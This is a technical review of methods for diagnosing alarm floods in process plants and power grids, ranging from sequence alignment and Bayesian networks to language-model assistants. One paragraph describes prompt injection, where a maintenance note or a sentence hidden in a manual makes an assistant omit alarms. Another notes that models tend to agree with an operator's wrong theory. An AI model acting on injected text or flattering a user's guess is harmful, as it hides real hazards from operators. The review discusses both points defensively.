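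The Smith-Waterman algorithm, which biologists use to find similar stretches of DNA or protein, can cope with such differences. It lines up two sequences, adds points where they agree, subtracts points where they differ, and finds the pair of stretches with the highest score. This is called local alignment because it can ignore whatever comes before or after those stretches. The related Needleman-Wunsch algorithm aligns both sequences from end to end, which suits two complete floods but penalizes a flood still in progress for every alarm that has not sounded yet.

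Suppose a past flood consisted of the alarms A B C D E: a pump trip, low flow, low pressure, low level and high temperature. The current flood so far is A C B D. A match earns 2 points and a mismatch costs 1, the same sample values as in *BioSEAL* (2019), a paper on hardware for comparing genetic sequences. Skipping an alarm in either flood, which leaves a gap, also costs 1. The algorithm fills a table with one row for each current alarm and one column for each past alarm, using the rule

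H(i, j) = max{ 0, H(i−1, j−1) + s(i, j), H(i−1, j) − 1, H(i, j−1) − 1 }.

Here s(i, j) is +2 if the two alarms are the same and −1 if they are not. Each of the other two terms skips one alarm. The zero lets the algorithm drop a poor beginning and start again. Cells outside the table count as zero.

| Current flood | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
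| B | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The best score is 4, in the cell where the row and column for D meet. Working back from there, the algorithm matches A, C and D for 6 points and loses 2 by skipping one B in each flood. Matching B and skipping C instead gives the same total. If the four alarms had arrived in the original order, the score would have been 8. If E sounds next, the software only needs to add one row, and the best score rises to 6. Parvez uses this row-by-row update to follow a flood while it is happening.

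A large plant may have records of many past alarm floods, so Parvez first discards any that came from unrelated parts of the plant or share too few alarms with the current one. At the start of one refinery flood, 11 past floods passed these filters. The software ranked them, then revised the ranking nine minutes later, after eight more alarms had arrived.

Hu also gives more weight to higher-priority alarms. With three priority levels, matching an emergency alarm earns 6 points, a high-priority alarm 4.5 and a low-priority alarm 3. This weighting helps only if the plant has assigned its priorities sensibly.

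### Alarms that arrive almost together

In the worked example, swapping B and C reduces the match score to half its maximum. The swap may mean nothing, because small differences in detection or transmission time can decide which alarm the log lists first. Hu shows an industrial alarm flood in which three alarms came within about a second of each other, and two of them, including the only emergency alarm, have the same time stamp.

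Parvez therefore uses a version of the algorithm that tolerates small changes of order. Where the past flood has B and the current flood has C, the software looks for the nearest B in the current flood. If that B is *d* seconds away from C, it gives the pair a weight

w = exp(−d² / 2σ²),

where σ sets how many seconds of disorder to allow. With the points used above, the pair then scores −1 + 3w, which runs from −1 for a plain mismatch to 2 for a full match. If B and C are one second apart and σ is two seconds, w is 0.88 and each swapped pair earns about 1.65. The total becomes 7.3 out of 8. If they are ten seconds apart, the weight is practically zero and the best score stays at 4.

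*Pattern Mining of Alarm Flood Sequences Using an Improved PrefixSpan Algorithm*, by Zhu, Jin and colleagues, builds a similar tolerance into a method that searches for patterns shared by different floods. The value of σ needs care, because setting it too high also hides real differences in order. In a fast electrical fault, for example, a cause can come just two seconds before its effect.

A false match can look persuasive. The screen might show "87% similar to the flood of 14 March, cause: cooling-water pump failure" above two aligned columns of alarms. But the shared alarms may be consequential ones that any loss of flow would set off, while the one alarm that points to a different fault falls in a gap in the alignment. The display should make unmatched alarms as prominent as matched ones. It also needs a minimum score, below which it reports that no past flood is similar, because even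 a new fault has a best match. Parvez adds that a flood can stop resembling the past floods it matched at first. The corrective action suggested in the first few minutes may then be wrong.

### Classifying a flood before it is over

Alignment compares the current flood with one past flood at a time. A classifier learns from many labelled examples which alarms distinguish one kind of fault from another. After four alarms it might estimate a 60% chance of a pump trip, 30% for a power failure and 10% for a blocked filter, and revise these figures with each new alarm. One method in Parvez's survey gives greater weight to early alarms, which are less likely to be knock-on effects. Engineers also need to train the classifier on floods cut short after five or ten alarms, rather than only on complete ones, because in the control room it has to classify floods that are still in progress.

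Labelling the examples is slow. In the AEMO project, the team first searched for incidents by looking at bursts of alarms, but some major incidents had no large burst. Starting from incidents in the operators' logs and having an operator mark the alarms that belonged to each was more efficient. The software could also automatically label every alarm from the affected substations within 30 minutes before or after the log entry. This hour-long window includes some unrelated alarms, so the scheme gives these labels less weight than an operator's.

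The prototype used five features of each alarm: its location, its category, its priority, the equipment it came from and whether it had switched on or off. From these, a neural network with two hidden layers classified the alarm as part of an incident or not. The team trained the network on 3,271 alarms, 262 of which belonged to incidents, and tested it on another 82.

The network was right on 76 of the 82 test alarms, or about 93%. A program that always answered "no" would still have scored 80%, because 66 of the alarms did not belong to an incident. The result does not show how many of the 16 incident alarms the network found. If all six errors were misses, it overlooked more than a third of them. Kelly warns that the sample is small and that the accuracy needs further tests.

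A more fundamental limit is that none of the prototype's features describe the time or the surrounding alarms. The same signal from the same breaker always gets the same label, whether it arrives during a storm or on a quiet afternoon. The prototype therefore labels individual alarms and does not yet classify an alarm flood that is still in progress, which would require data on which alarms had already sounded and when.

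Having flagged an alarm, the prototype searches for the most similar one in its labelled archive. It converts each alarm's features into numbers and calculates the distance

D = (Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

With p = 1, the formula adds up the differences (the Manhattan distance), and with p = 2 it gives the straight-line distance (the Euclidean distance). Kelly's report has the two names the wrong way round. A distance of zero means the encoded alarms are identical, but other values are hard to interpret. For example, if the software numbers the substations, number 12 appears closer to 13 than to 200, even if 12 and 13 are at opposite ends of the grid.

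During testing, the team also noticed that a breaker opened for planned maintenance can produce the same alarm as one that opens because of a fault. Matching one to the other would mislead the operator, so the prototype checks alarms against the list of planned outages and marks any connection. It ran on AEMO's systems with real archived alarms, but in 2024 it was not yet part of live operations.

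In *Real-Time Machine Learning for Power Grid SCADA Alarm Event Detection Decision Support*, Liu, Dalzell and colleagues describe related work by RMIT, EPRI and CSIRO, but their experiment was on a different task, detecting chattering alarms. They trained a network on 24 days of alarms and tested it on the 6,752 that arrived in the following hour. Testing on a later period is closer to real use than testing on randomly drawn alarms, though the single hour after midnight covers very few situations. A good chattering detector would help clean the log but would not show an operator what had gone wrong.

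When a classifier fails, it may show the operator a label that changes every minute. A wrong label that stays the same is more dangerous because the operator has less reason to question it. The percentages usually add up to 100 across the faults the classifier was trained on, so a new kind of fault still gets one of the existing labels, sometimes with a high percentage. An "unknown" category helps if engineers have tested it on faults they deliberately left out of the training data.

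### From sequence to cause

A group of alarms with a name still doesn't tell the operator which piece of equipment to look at first. One way to rank possible causes is transfer entropy, a measure of how much the history of one signal improves the prediction of another. For two alarms X and Y, in its simplest form, it is

T(X→Y) = Σ p(y′, y, x) · log₂ [ p(y′ | y, x) / p(y′ | y) ].

Here x and y are the current states (on or off) of alarms X and Y, and y′ is the state of Y one time step later. The sum covers every combination of states. The fraction compares a prediction of Y that uses both alarms with one that uses only Y. If X adds nothing to the prediction, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is zero.

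Suppose a silent low-flow alarm comes on in 1% of all minutes, but in 60% of the minutes that follow a pump alarm. The fraction for that combination is 60% divided by 1%, or 60, and its logarithm is about 5.9 bits. The formula weights this figure by how often the combination occurs. Software can calculate the measure in both directions for every pair of alarms and give the highest rank to alarms that predict many others but are predicted by few.

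Hu adapts transfer entropy to the irregular delays between alarms. He compares the results with those from surrogate signals to find out how large a value chance could produce. He also uses a "direct" version that tests whether one alarm still helps to predict another once a third is known. If a pump alarm leads to low flow and low flow leads to high temperature, this version can remove the misleading direct arrow from the pump to the temperature.

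All such methods need repeated examples. Hu recommends at least 27 activations of each alarm even to establish that two alarms are related. He considers this an improvement on earlier tests, which needed about 300. But a serious fault may happen only once in ten years, so the method is most informative about the small disturbances that occur every week.

The main problem is that one alarm can regularly precede another without causing it, and more data would not solve this. For example, a dip in the electricity supply may stop a pump at once and overheat a motor a few minutes later. The pump alarm then predicts the motor alarm, although repairing the pump would not stop the motor from overheating. The direct version helps only if the data include the supply voltage. A tight limit on a downstream flow and a loose limit on the upstream level can also reverse the order, so that the alarm for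 the effect sounds before the alarm for the cause.

The tool needs a plant diagram to separate cause from sequence. The diagram shows the pipes, cables and control signals between pieces of equipment, so the tool can reject any arrow that has no physical path. Hu checked two pairs of alarms against such knowledge. The first pair came from the fuel-gas flow to a burner and from one of the two lines that supply it. These alarms were typically 28 seconds apart, and their correlation was 0.57 after Hu allowed for the delay. Two older measures missed the connection because they require alarms to coincide closely. The second pair came from units with no connection between them. Even after Hu shifted the alarms in time to match as closely as possible, some were more than three hours apart, and the test correctly rejected the link.

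A plant diagram shows only which parts could affect which others. It may be out of date, or a closed valve may block a path it shows. The Tennessee Eastman study tried to derive the plant's connections from its alarms instead. Its case study used one fault, so the resulting map would show how that fault spreads and could miss connections that matter in other faults. A map derived from alarm sequences also cannot independently confirm a conclusion drawn from the same sequences.

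When a ranking fails, the screen may show a tidy tree of arrows with the wrong alarm, often just the earliest one, at the top and labelled "root cause". The true cause may not appear at all, because the ranking can only choose among recorded signals. The misreported valve at Milford Haven, for example, would have produced no alarm to rank. Where the tool has no physical evidence for a cause, "earliest related alarm" would be a more accurate label.

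### Weighing rival explanations with a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network includes possible faults alongside the alarms and measurements, so it can name a cause that has no alarm of its own. Each fault, measurement or control setting is a node, and arrows run from causes to effects. Every node has a table with the probability of each of its states, given the states of the nodes that point to it, its "parents". Multiplying the entries gives the probability of any complete situation:

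P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ).

Suppose nitrogen keeps up the pressure in a storage tank while a pump draws off the liquid. On any day, the nitrogen supply has a 0.7% chance of failing and the pressure sensor has a 0.3% chance of developing a fault. Assume that either event sets off the low-pressure alarm, nothing else does, and the two never happen together. When the alarm sounds, the probability that the nitrogen supply has failed is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3), or 0.7, and the probability that the sensor is faulty is 0.3.

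Now the operator looks at a second gauge, which gives the right indication 95% of the time. If it also reads low, the probability of a real loss becomes

(0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05) = 0.98.

If it reads normal, the same calculation gives 0.11. The calculation is valid only if the two instruments fail independently. If both draw on the same blocked pipe, the second reading adds almost no information, and the 98% is far too high.

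Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, built a network of this kind for a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. It detects faults by looking for readings that do not fit together. For a set of observations ε₁ to εₙ, it calculates

conf(ε) = log [ P(ε₁) × … × P(εₙ) / P(ε₁, …, εₙ) ].

A positive conflict value means that the observations are less likely to occur together than if they were unrelated. Suppose automatic control is on 90% of the time and the nitrogen flow is low 5% of the time, but both are true only 0.5% of the time. The conflict is log(0.045 / 0.005), or about 2.2. To test whether a fault explains the conflict, the network adds the fault to the observations and recalculates the value. Suppose a failed control valve has a prior probability of 0.5% and always causes low flow, whether or not automatic control is on.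 Adding it lowers the value to −3.0, so this fault resolves the conflict and becomes the diagnosis.

The network's first diagnosis can fit the observations and still be wrong. In one scenario, the main nitrogen supply fails, but the network initially reports a failed control valve because either fault could cause the low flow. When the conflict remains ten seconds later, the network changes its diagnosis to the supply. An operator would see one definite fault replace another. If the screen listed both faults from the start, along with the observation that would distinguish them, the operator would know what to check.

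Engineers can read and correct a Bayesian network, which is a considerable advantage over a neural network, but only if someone checks it for errors. Mietkiewicz and colleagues calculate the tank pressure from the gas law with a temperature of 298 and a molecular mass of 28. These values are right for nitrogen at 298 kelvin (25 °C), but the paper describes them as 298 degrees Celsius and the mass of methanol. The mislabelling doesn't affect the calculated pressure, but the same confusion in a sensor setting or a probability table could make every diagnosis wrong while the percentages on the screen still looked plausible.

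### From diagnosis to advice

Knowing the probable cause doesn't settle what to do. An influence diagram extends a Bayesian network with the operator's possible actions and the cost or benefit of each outcome. For every action *a*, it multiplies the utility U of each outcome by its probability, given the evidence ε, and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) · P(h | ε),

where *h* runs through the possible states of the plant. It recommends the action with the highest expected utility, which is the same as the lowest expected cost.

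In the nitrogen tank example, the alarm has just sounded and nobody has checked the second gauge. The operator can switch to a backup supply or wait. Switching incurs a loss of 1 unit whether or not the alarm is real. Waiting incurs no loss if the sensor is faulty, but a loss of 20 units if the pressure is falling.

| Action | Real loss (probability 0.7) | Sensor fault (probability 0.3) | Expected cost |
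|---|---|---|---|
| Switch supply | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 20 | 0 | 14 |

Switching is clearly better. If *p* is the probability of a real loss, the expected penalty is 20*p* for waiting and 1 for switching, so switching is better whenever *p* exceeds 0.05.

With this threshold, the tool should keep recommending the switch even if the second gauge reads normal. The probability of a real loss then drops to 0.11, but waiting still has an expected cost of 2.2. In about nine of ten such cases, the operator will later find nothing wrong with the pressure. A tool that shows only "switch supply" will soon seem unreliable, although its advice is sound. It would be better to show that the sensor is probably at fault and that switching is a low-cost precaution in case the loss is real.

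The calculation also shows which checks are worth an operator's time. Here, checking the second gauge cannot change the decision, because switching is right whatever the gauge reads. If switching cost 5 units, the threshold would rise to 0.25, and waiting would be better after a normal reading. Checking the gauge would then lower the average cost from 5 units to 4.1, provided the operator could read it before the pressure dropped too far.

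Mietkiewicz and colleagues' tool uses a dynamic influence diagram, which repeats the calculation over ten one-minute steps. It predicts the pressure at each step and searches for the actions with the lowest expected cost, valuing a tank explosion at about a million dollars. When the main nitrogen supply fails, the tool recommends switching to the backup. Little nitrogen flows during the two minutes this takes, so the tool also recommends slowing the pump to reduce the fall in pressure.

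An influence diagram usually works with ranges rather than exact values. In an earlier account, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Influence Diagram-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework and Application for Decision Support*, the choices for the nitrogen flow run from 0–1 to 6–7 cubic metres an hour. To obtain an exact setting, the team added reinforcement learning. The software learns a value Q for taking action *a* in situation *s*:

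Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ].

In the 2024 version, the reward *r* is higher the closer the process stays to its targets. The second term is the value of the best action *a′* in the next situation *s′*, and the factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The software learned these values by trying actions on the simulator.

The tool shows the learned component's suggestion only if it falls within the range recommended by the influence diagram. In the scenario with a failed pressure controller, the diagram recommends a flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour, and the learned component suggests 5.6. If the learned component had suggested 8, the tool would have shown only the range. This protects against errors in the learned component, but not against a wrong range from the diagram.

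The approach is hard to extend to a whole plant. If pressure depends on two other quantities and each of the three has ten ranges, its probability table has 1,000 entries. With twenty ranges each, it has 8,000, and the diagram repeats such tables at every time step. Mietkiewicz and colleagues modelled the tank in some detail but considered it infeasible to model the complete process within their project. They built a smaller model that covered only a fault in the heat-recovery section. In a trial, 48 volunteers, mostly students, used the simulator with or without the tool. The tool sped up their reactions but reduced one measure of their situation awareness.

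An operator can't tell from a recommendation such as "Set the nitrogen flow to 5.6" whether the diagram was based on the wrong fault or left out the cost of taking nitrogen from another unit. The precise figure may even make bad advice more convincing. To judge the advice, the operator needs to see the assumed fault, the predicted pressure and the cost of the next-best action.

### Learning responses from operator logs

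Plants already store years of operators' actions in the historian, so software can learn responses from that record instead of using physical equations. It can collect the actions that followed each type of alarm and suggest the most common one. Kelly proposes a related addition to the AEMO prototype. When the software recognised an incident, it could immediately show the constraint equations (the limits on how the market may use the grid) that operators had applied in similar cases.

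Predicting operators' responses from the log is useful for retrieving past practice, but it has a basic flaw as a guide to the best response, because the log records what operators did and not what would have worked best. The most frequent response to many alarms is to acknowledge them and carry on, so a model that predicts operators' behaviour perfectly would recommend doing the same.

A model can still give poor advice when the data include outcomes. Suppose a plant has had 100 low-pressure alarms. Operators waited in 80 cases, and 4 of these ended in a trip. They switched to the backup supply in the other 20, and 6 of these ended in a trip. The trip rate is 5% after waiting and 30% after switching, so a simple model would advise operators to wait. But operators had switched when the pressure was falling fast and a trip was already likely. A fair comparison would include only cases with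 a similar rate of fall, and operators may hardly ever have waited when the pressure was falling fast.

Much of what operators do is also missing from the log. A phone call to the field, a valve turned by hand or a decision to watch and wait may leave no entry. Some logged actions were responses to a different problem, as Chevron's engineers found when they tried to learn responses from their records. Once a tool is in use, the log also accumulates responses that operators made on the tool's advice. Retraining the model on these can steadily increase its confidence scores for its own earlier suggestions.

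Reinforcement learning from logs alone does not remove these flaws. It can assign a high value to an action that operators almost never took, because the logs contain no case in which that action went wrong. Mietkiewicz and colleagues avoided this by training on a simulator, as ENEOS and Yokogawa did at Yokkaichi. The result then depends on how accurately the simulator reproduces a process upset.

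An operator who sees "recommended: reset controller (83%)" on screen could easily read it as an 83% chance of success, when it means only that 83% of past responses were resets. A far more useful message would be "Operators did this in 10 of 12 similar cases; the alarm returned within an hour in 7", because it shows that the usual response often fails. Plants can safely use their logs in this form, or as a source of candidate responses for experts to test on a simulator. If operators also record why they chose an action and what they expected it to do, reviewers can later separate deliberate responses from habits.

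## Summarising alarms and drafting advice with language models

When a tank fills up unexpectedly, the best clue may be a month-old note in the shift log, such as "outlet strainer blocked again, cleaned it, level OK by 3". The statistical models described so far can't easily use such a note, because they work on alarm tags, times and measured values. A language model, which learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word, can read the note, match it with a written procedure and summarise the result in a few clear sentences. But it produces false sentences in the same way as true ones, so the reliability of its advice depends heavily on the software around it.

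### One alarm from trigger to screen

The chip maker NVIDIA published a design for such an assistant in *Building an Analysis AI Agent for Industrial Alarm Management with NVIDIA Nemotron* (2026). The assistant takes one alarm, with the related sensor readings and machine details, and is meant to return an "evidence package" within seconds. This is a vendor's design for its own products. In the post's results section, NVIDIA claims that the agent speeds up every step but gives no measured accuracy or response time. The post is still a useful guide to the assistant's parts, which the high-level alarm at 85% on the tank, here called T-12, can illustrate.

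In NVIDIA's design, either a filter on the incoming alarms or an operator's click starts the assistant. A filter saves time, but during an alarm flood it could start the assistant dozens of times for one fault unless other software has grouped the alarms first. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) describes an open-source test platform in which a statistical monitor, rather than an alarm, starts the language model. The monitor compares 42 measurements and controller outputs from a simulated plant with normal operation, and starts the model after three abnormal samples in a row, taken half a minute apart.

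Ordinary software then collects the facts. NVIDIA's agent queries a database for recent alarms and readings from the relevant sensors. For T-12, it might find that 40 cubic metres an hour flow in and 28 flow out, and that the controller has opened the outlet valve from 60% to 100% in the last ten minutes. For broader questions, such as which alarms were common on a group of machines in recent months, a language model writes the database query. A query with the wrong tag or time zone can return real readings from the wrong sensor or period, so engineers should write and test the queries used for every alarm.

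The assistant also searches the plant's documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, software splits manuals, procedures and old work orders into short passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the question in the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers and gives them to the language model. A search for "tank filling up" can therefore find a procedure headed "high level". The method is worse at telling pump P-101A from P-101B, because passages about them mean nearly the same thing, so the tool also needs an exact keyword search. NVIDIA's agent also searches past repair tickets to see whether the same pattern has occurred and whether the repair worked.

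Specialist programs analyse the measurements. NVIDIA's examples include anomaly detection and the Fourier transform, which separates a vibration signal into its frequencies and can help distinguish a failing bearing from a faulty sensor. For the tank, simple arithmetic is enough. If T-12 holds 20 cubic metres, a surplus of 12 cubic metres an hour raises the level by one percentage point a minute. The level sensor shows the same rate, so the rise is probably real. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (Lim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar division of work on an electrically heated test rig, where ChatGPT plans the analysis, calls the analytical tools and puts sensor data and simulation results into words.

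From all this, NVIDIA's language model drafts an observation, a probable root cause, a remedy and a recommended action. The agent checks the draft against a policy and a confidence threshold, and a content-safety model screens it. Drafts that pass get an "auto-dispatch" flag, and the rest go to a technician with the evidence attached. This may be acceptable for maintenance work orders, where a mistake might waste an hour of someone's time. If the flag released a change to the process, a confidence score would replace the operator's decision, and the tool would no longer be advisory. The content-safety model would offer little protection, because such models look for harmful text, and an instruction such as "close the outlet valve" contains none.

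Finally, the result appears on the operator's screen. NVIDIA describes an operator waiting for the alarm's row to turn green. In many control rooms green means equipment is running or normal, so a finished draft needs a different mark.

### Al Lar Ma and its knowledge graph

EPRI's assistant for power grids, Al Lar Ma, answers questions about alarms and network data. Kelly, Shah and colleagues presented it at the power-industry association CIGRE in *Al Lar Ma* (2026), and EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) shows its screens. The assistant stores its data as a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them. The graph might record, for example, that alarm 4411 came from breaker B7, and that B7 connects transformer T1 to the grid. If an operator asks which recent alarms affect T1, a word search misses alarm 4411 because its text mentions only the breaker,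 but a graph query finds it by following the links from T1 to B7 to the alarm.

The tool displays the graph, a table of results and a written explanation together, so an operator can compare the explanation with the table. It can also find chattering alarms and count alarms by hour. An expert setting shortens the explanations. EPRI's *Control Room of the Future Stage 3 Final Report* describes an earlier prototype that EPRI built on synthetic alarm data. EPRI has also put a public demonstration of the current tool online.

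EPRI says that the tool keeps operational data separate from the language model and that built-in guardrails "eliminate hallucinations" (invented statements). This claim is too strong. Keeping the data separate can ensure that every alarm in the table comes from the database. But if the software turns a question about voltage alarms into a search for high-voltage alarms only, the table will leave out low-voltage alarms, and the explanation may not mention the gap. The 2026 version adds basic suggested actions. These are judgements rather than records, so separating the data cannot guarantee that they are correct.

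A knowledge graph also takes a lot of work to build and maintain. The one in OperAItor has 680 entries and 1,157 links for a simulated plant with only 22 alarms. Its search starts from the active alarms, the three most likely faults and the most abnormal measurements. It follows links one step in each direction, then adds the actions that affect what it has found. This keeps the language model's input short, but a cause several links away may be left out.

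### What to leave to other software

The main advantage of a language model over the statistical methods is that it can use free text. Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation*, studied the monitoring of rotating machinery in the process industry. The monitoring systems detect most faults, but analysts find fewer than 20% of the alarms informative. Analysts' notes and maintenance work orders often record what was actually wrong, such as a damaged sensor cable. The team built agents that retrieve these texts together with the vibration signals. The agents can then work on questions that cannot be answered from alarm counts, such as which drying cylinders have needed the most extra lubrication. The results were encouraging but preliminary, and the team judged them with the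 help of one experienced analyst.

Language models are much less suited to calculation. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) compares a model's temperature predictions for a small heater with the solution of the heat equations. Between 3 and 30 seconds, the true temperature rose by 0.5 degrees and the predicted temperature by 3.7 degrees. In the paper's examples, a model ignored heat losses or covered the whole period in one large step. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but a few lines of tested code give the right answer reliably.

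Code should count alarms, sort time stamps, convert units and calculate flow balances, probabilities and the time left before a trip. It should also insert the results into the draft, because a language model can get a number wrong when retyping it.

### A draft that an operator can check

A useful draft separates what the instruments show from what the model infers. For T-12, it could look like this:

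| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Observation | Level 85%, rising 1 point a minute. Trip at 95% in about 10 minutes; act within 8. |
| Likely cause | Outlet valve stuck partly closed. |
| Evidence for | Valve command rose from 60% to 100%, but outflow stayed at 28 m³/h. Same pattern on 3 March, when the valve had stuck. |
| Evidence against | Valve position signal shows 100% open. Same pattern on 19 June, when the outlet strainer was blocked. |
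| Suggested step | Cut inflow from 40 to 25 m³/h. Send a field operator to look at the valve. |
| Procedure | OP-12-07, revision 5, step 3, with a link to the full text. |
| What would disprove it | The valve stem is fully open, or the pressure drop across the strainer is high. |

NVIDIA's four-part record has no separate field for contrary evidence. OperAItor's diagnosis step asks the language model for evidence for and against each possible fault, and for checks an operator could make to tell the faults apart. The procedure field follows *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues, 2025), which calls for an assistant for a particle detector at CERN to show the identifier, version and date of every passage it uses.

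The last field is especially valuable because it directs the operator to evidence outside the draft. In this case, the operator can also cut the inflow before finding the cause, because that is the right response whether the valve is stuck or the strainer is blocked. But the language model writes the evidence both for and against its diagnosis, and it may list weak objections or propose a test that takes an hour. Engineers should therefore prepare the checks for common alarms in advance.

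### How drafts go wrong

Invented details are the easiest errors to detect. If a draft tells the operator to open bypass valve HV-1207 and no such valve exists, a program can find the error by checking every tag against the plant's equipment list. OperAItor rejects commands with unknown targets or setpoints outside the permitted range. The software can avoid inventing procedure steps by copying them directly from the document. However, the lookup cannot detect a real tag used in the wrong place, so the command would pass if it named HV-1217, a valve on the neighbouring tank.

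Operators are less likely to notice when a summary leaves something out. For example, if a cooling-water failure sets off 59 alarms, the summary might omit a 60th alarm, for low oil pressure on a compressor, that has a separate cause. Some tools shorten long inputs deliberately. Alhazmi's software cut its reports during alarm floods in a fixed order of priority. This method is predictable, but it depends on the priorities being set well. Ordinary software can compare the summary with the alarm list and report "59 of 60 covered", with a link to the missing alarm. But if the model wrongly lists low oil pressure as a result of the cooling failure, this check will count all 60 alarms as covered and miss the error.

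A draft can also name the wrong cause even when all its facts are correct. On T-12, the valve command is high and the outflow is low whether the valve has stuck or the strainer is blocked, so an operator can't tell which has happened by checking the citations. OperAItor's ADMIT rules accept measurements and plant records as evidence for an action but treat the language model's diagnosis as a hypothesis. Vyas and Mercangöz point out that an action can satisfy these rules and still harm the process. Listing rival causes, or calculating their probabilities with a Bayesian network, helps more. Both methods cover only causes that someone has thought of, and OperAItor's diagnosis step chooses from a fixed catalogue of faults.

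Procedures go out of date. Suppose engineers replaced T-12's strainer, and revision 5 of the procedure superseded revision 4. If a question's wording is closer to revision 4, the search may return the old steps. Mermer and colleagues propose that experts give each document a period of validity and that the system retire superseded versions or mark them as obsolete. Their proposal contains no test results, and the scheme depends on people keeping the documents current. If the plant replaces the strainer without revising the procedure, the software will label the wrong steps as valid.

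Language models often sound equally sure whether the evidence is strong or weak. *A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture* (Wu, 2025) runs the model several times and measures confidence by the share of runs that agree, rather than by the model's own statement of its confidence. It then adjusts this figure on cases with known answers, so that about 80% of the diagnoses marked "80%" are correct. This adjustment, called calibration, may fail for a new kind of fault. Agreement between runs also has limits. If nine of ten runs identify T-12's valve as the cause, their agreement adds little evidence, because all ten used the same readings and past work orders.

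An operator's mistaken theory can make the model's answer wrong, because language models tend to agree with a theory in the question. Suppose the operator types, "The level sensor on T-12 is drifting again, isn't it?" The reply may list past sensor faults and omit the flow balance, which shows that the level really is rising. To avoid this, the tool can draft its diagnosis before the operator asks anything and keep it on the screen. That does not help if the previous shift wrote "sensor drifting" in the log, because the first draft will draw on the same theory.

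A second call to the same model is a doubtful safeguard against these errors, because the model may make the same mistake twice. In tests of OperAItor with its smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, the plant stopped in 13 of 20 scenarios without any review of the model's actions, and in 15 when the same model reviewed them.

Text in the plant's records can also act as an instruction to the model. A contractor might write "ignore high-level alarms on T-12 until Friday" for colleagues during a test. Months later, the assistant might retrieve the note and leave those alarms out of its summary. An attacker could hide a similar sentence in a supplier's manual, a technique known as prompt injection. Mermer and colleagues plan to filter both the retrieved text and the model's output, and to give the assistant only read access at first. A filter could easily pass the contractor's sentence because it looks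 like any other maintenance note. Read-only access would not prevent the omission either, so the full alarm list should always reach the screen without passing through the language model.

### Retrieval, fine-tuning and combined methods in tests

A plant can retrieve specialist knowledge for each question or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples from the field. Damarla and Zhu (2026), in *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring*, tested both approaches on FailureSensorIQ, a set of 2,667 multiple-choice questions from IBM Research. A typical question is which sensor best reveals a winding fault in an electric motor. They used 2,133 questions for training and the other 534 for testing. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model that anyone can download. The retrieval method used no language model and instead scored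 each answer by its similarity to right and wrong answers in the training questions.

| Method | Original questions | Simple changes | Complex changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search by keywords and meaning | 73.4% | 29.2% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no examples | 55.4% | 15.2% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, examples in the prompt | 54.5% | 19.5% | 18.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 88.0% | 43.1% | 40.8% |

The changes included reworded questions, shuffled or relabelled answers and extra wrong answers. Random guessing would score about 28% on the original set. The fine-tuned model did best throughout, but it lost more than half its accuracy, which suggests that it had partly learned the form of the questions. The random split may have contributed to this, because it can put closely related questions in both the training set and the test set.

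Damarla and Zhu never gave the retrieved material to the language model, so their study does not show whether retrieval or fine-tuning is better for an alarm assistant. Retrieval has a practical advantage for procedures because a new revision can be retrieved as soon as it is indexed, while a fine-tuned model may repeat the old steps until someone retrains it.

Wu used a language model to check a statistical classifier's answers and produce the final diagnosis. The test used 2,100 vibration samples from healthy machines and from machines with six types of fault, such as misalignment or bearing damage. The classifier, a simple relative of the Bayesian network, was right in 67.1% of cases. Accuracy rose to 95.7% when Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a language model that can also read images, received the classifier's answer, the numerical features and charts of the signal. Calibration cut the average gap between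 stated confidence and actual accuracy from about 19 percentage points to 4.

When the two methods disagree, the system uses the language model's diagnosis only if the model's confidence is above a threshold and exceeds the classifier's by a set margin. Otherwise, the system gives no diagnosis and asks for a manual review or more data. This rule would suit an alarm assistant, but Wu's figures need independent confirmation. The paper describes the data as simulated in one place and as coming from a real industrial environment in another. Two of its risk measures should add up to 1 by definition, but their total is 1.48 for the basic classifier. Wu also gives no result for the language model alone, so it is unclear whether the classifier contributed anything.

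### Checking a draft and trying again

An automatic check can help a model correct a bad draft by telling it what was wrong. Vyas and Mercangöz (2024) tested this idea with a team of agents in *Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models*. One agent plays the operator and proposes an action, a validator checks it, and a reprompter turns any objection into a new request. The paper reports that on a fairly simple control task, retries raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5-turbo from 60% to 85%, while GPT-4o exceeded 99%.

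In the 2025 study, the agents had to find a permitted route from a fault to normal operation through a map of 4 to 25 plant states. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini always found one within five retries, usually on the first attempt. Llama 3.2 3B succeeded on only 30% of the largest maps. Several models proposed routes they had already tried, despite instructions not to. A standard route-finding algorithm solves such maps perfectly, so the test mainly measures how well the models follow instructions and respond to corrections.

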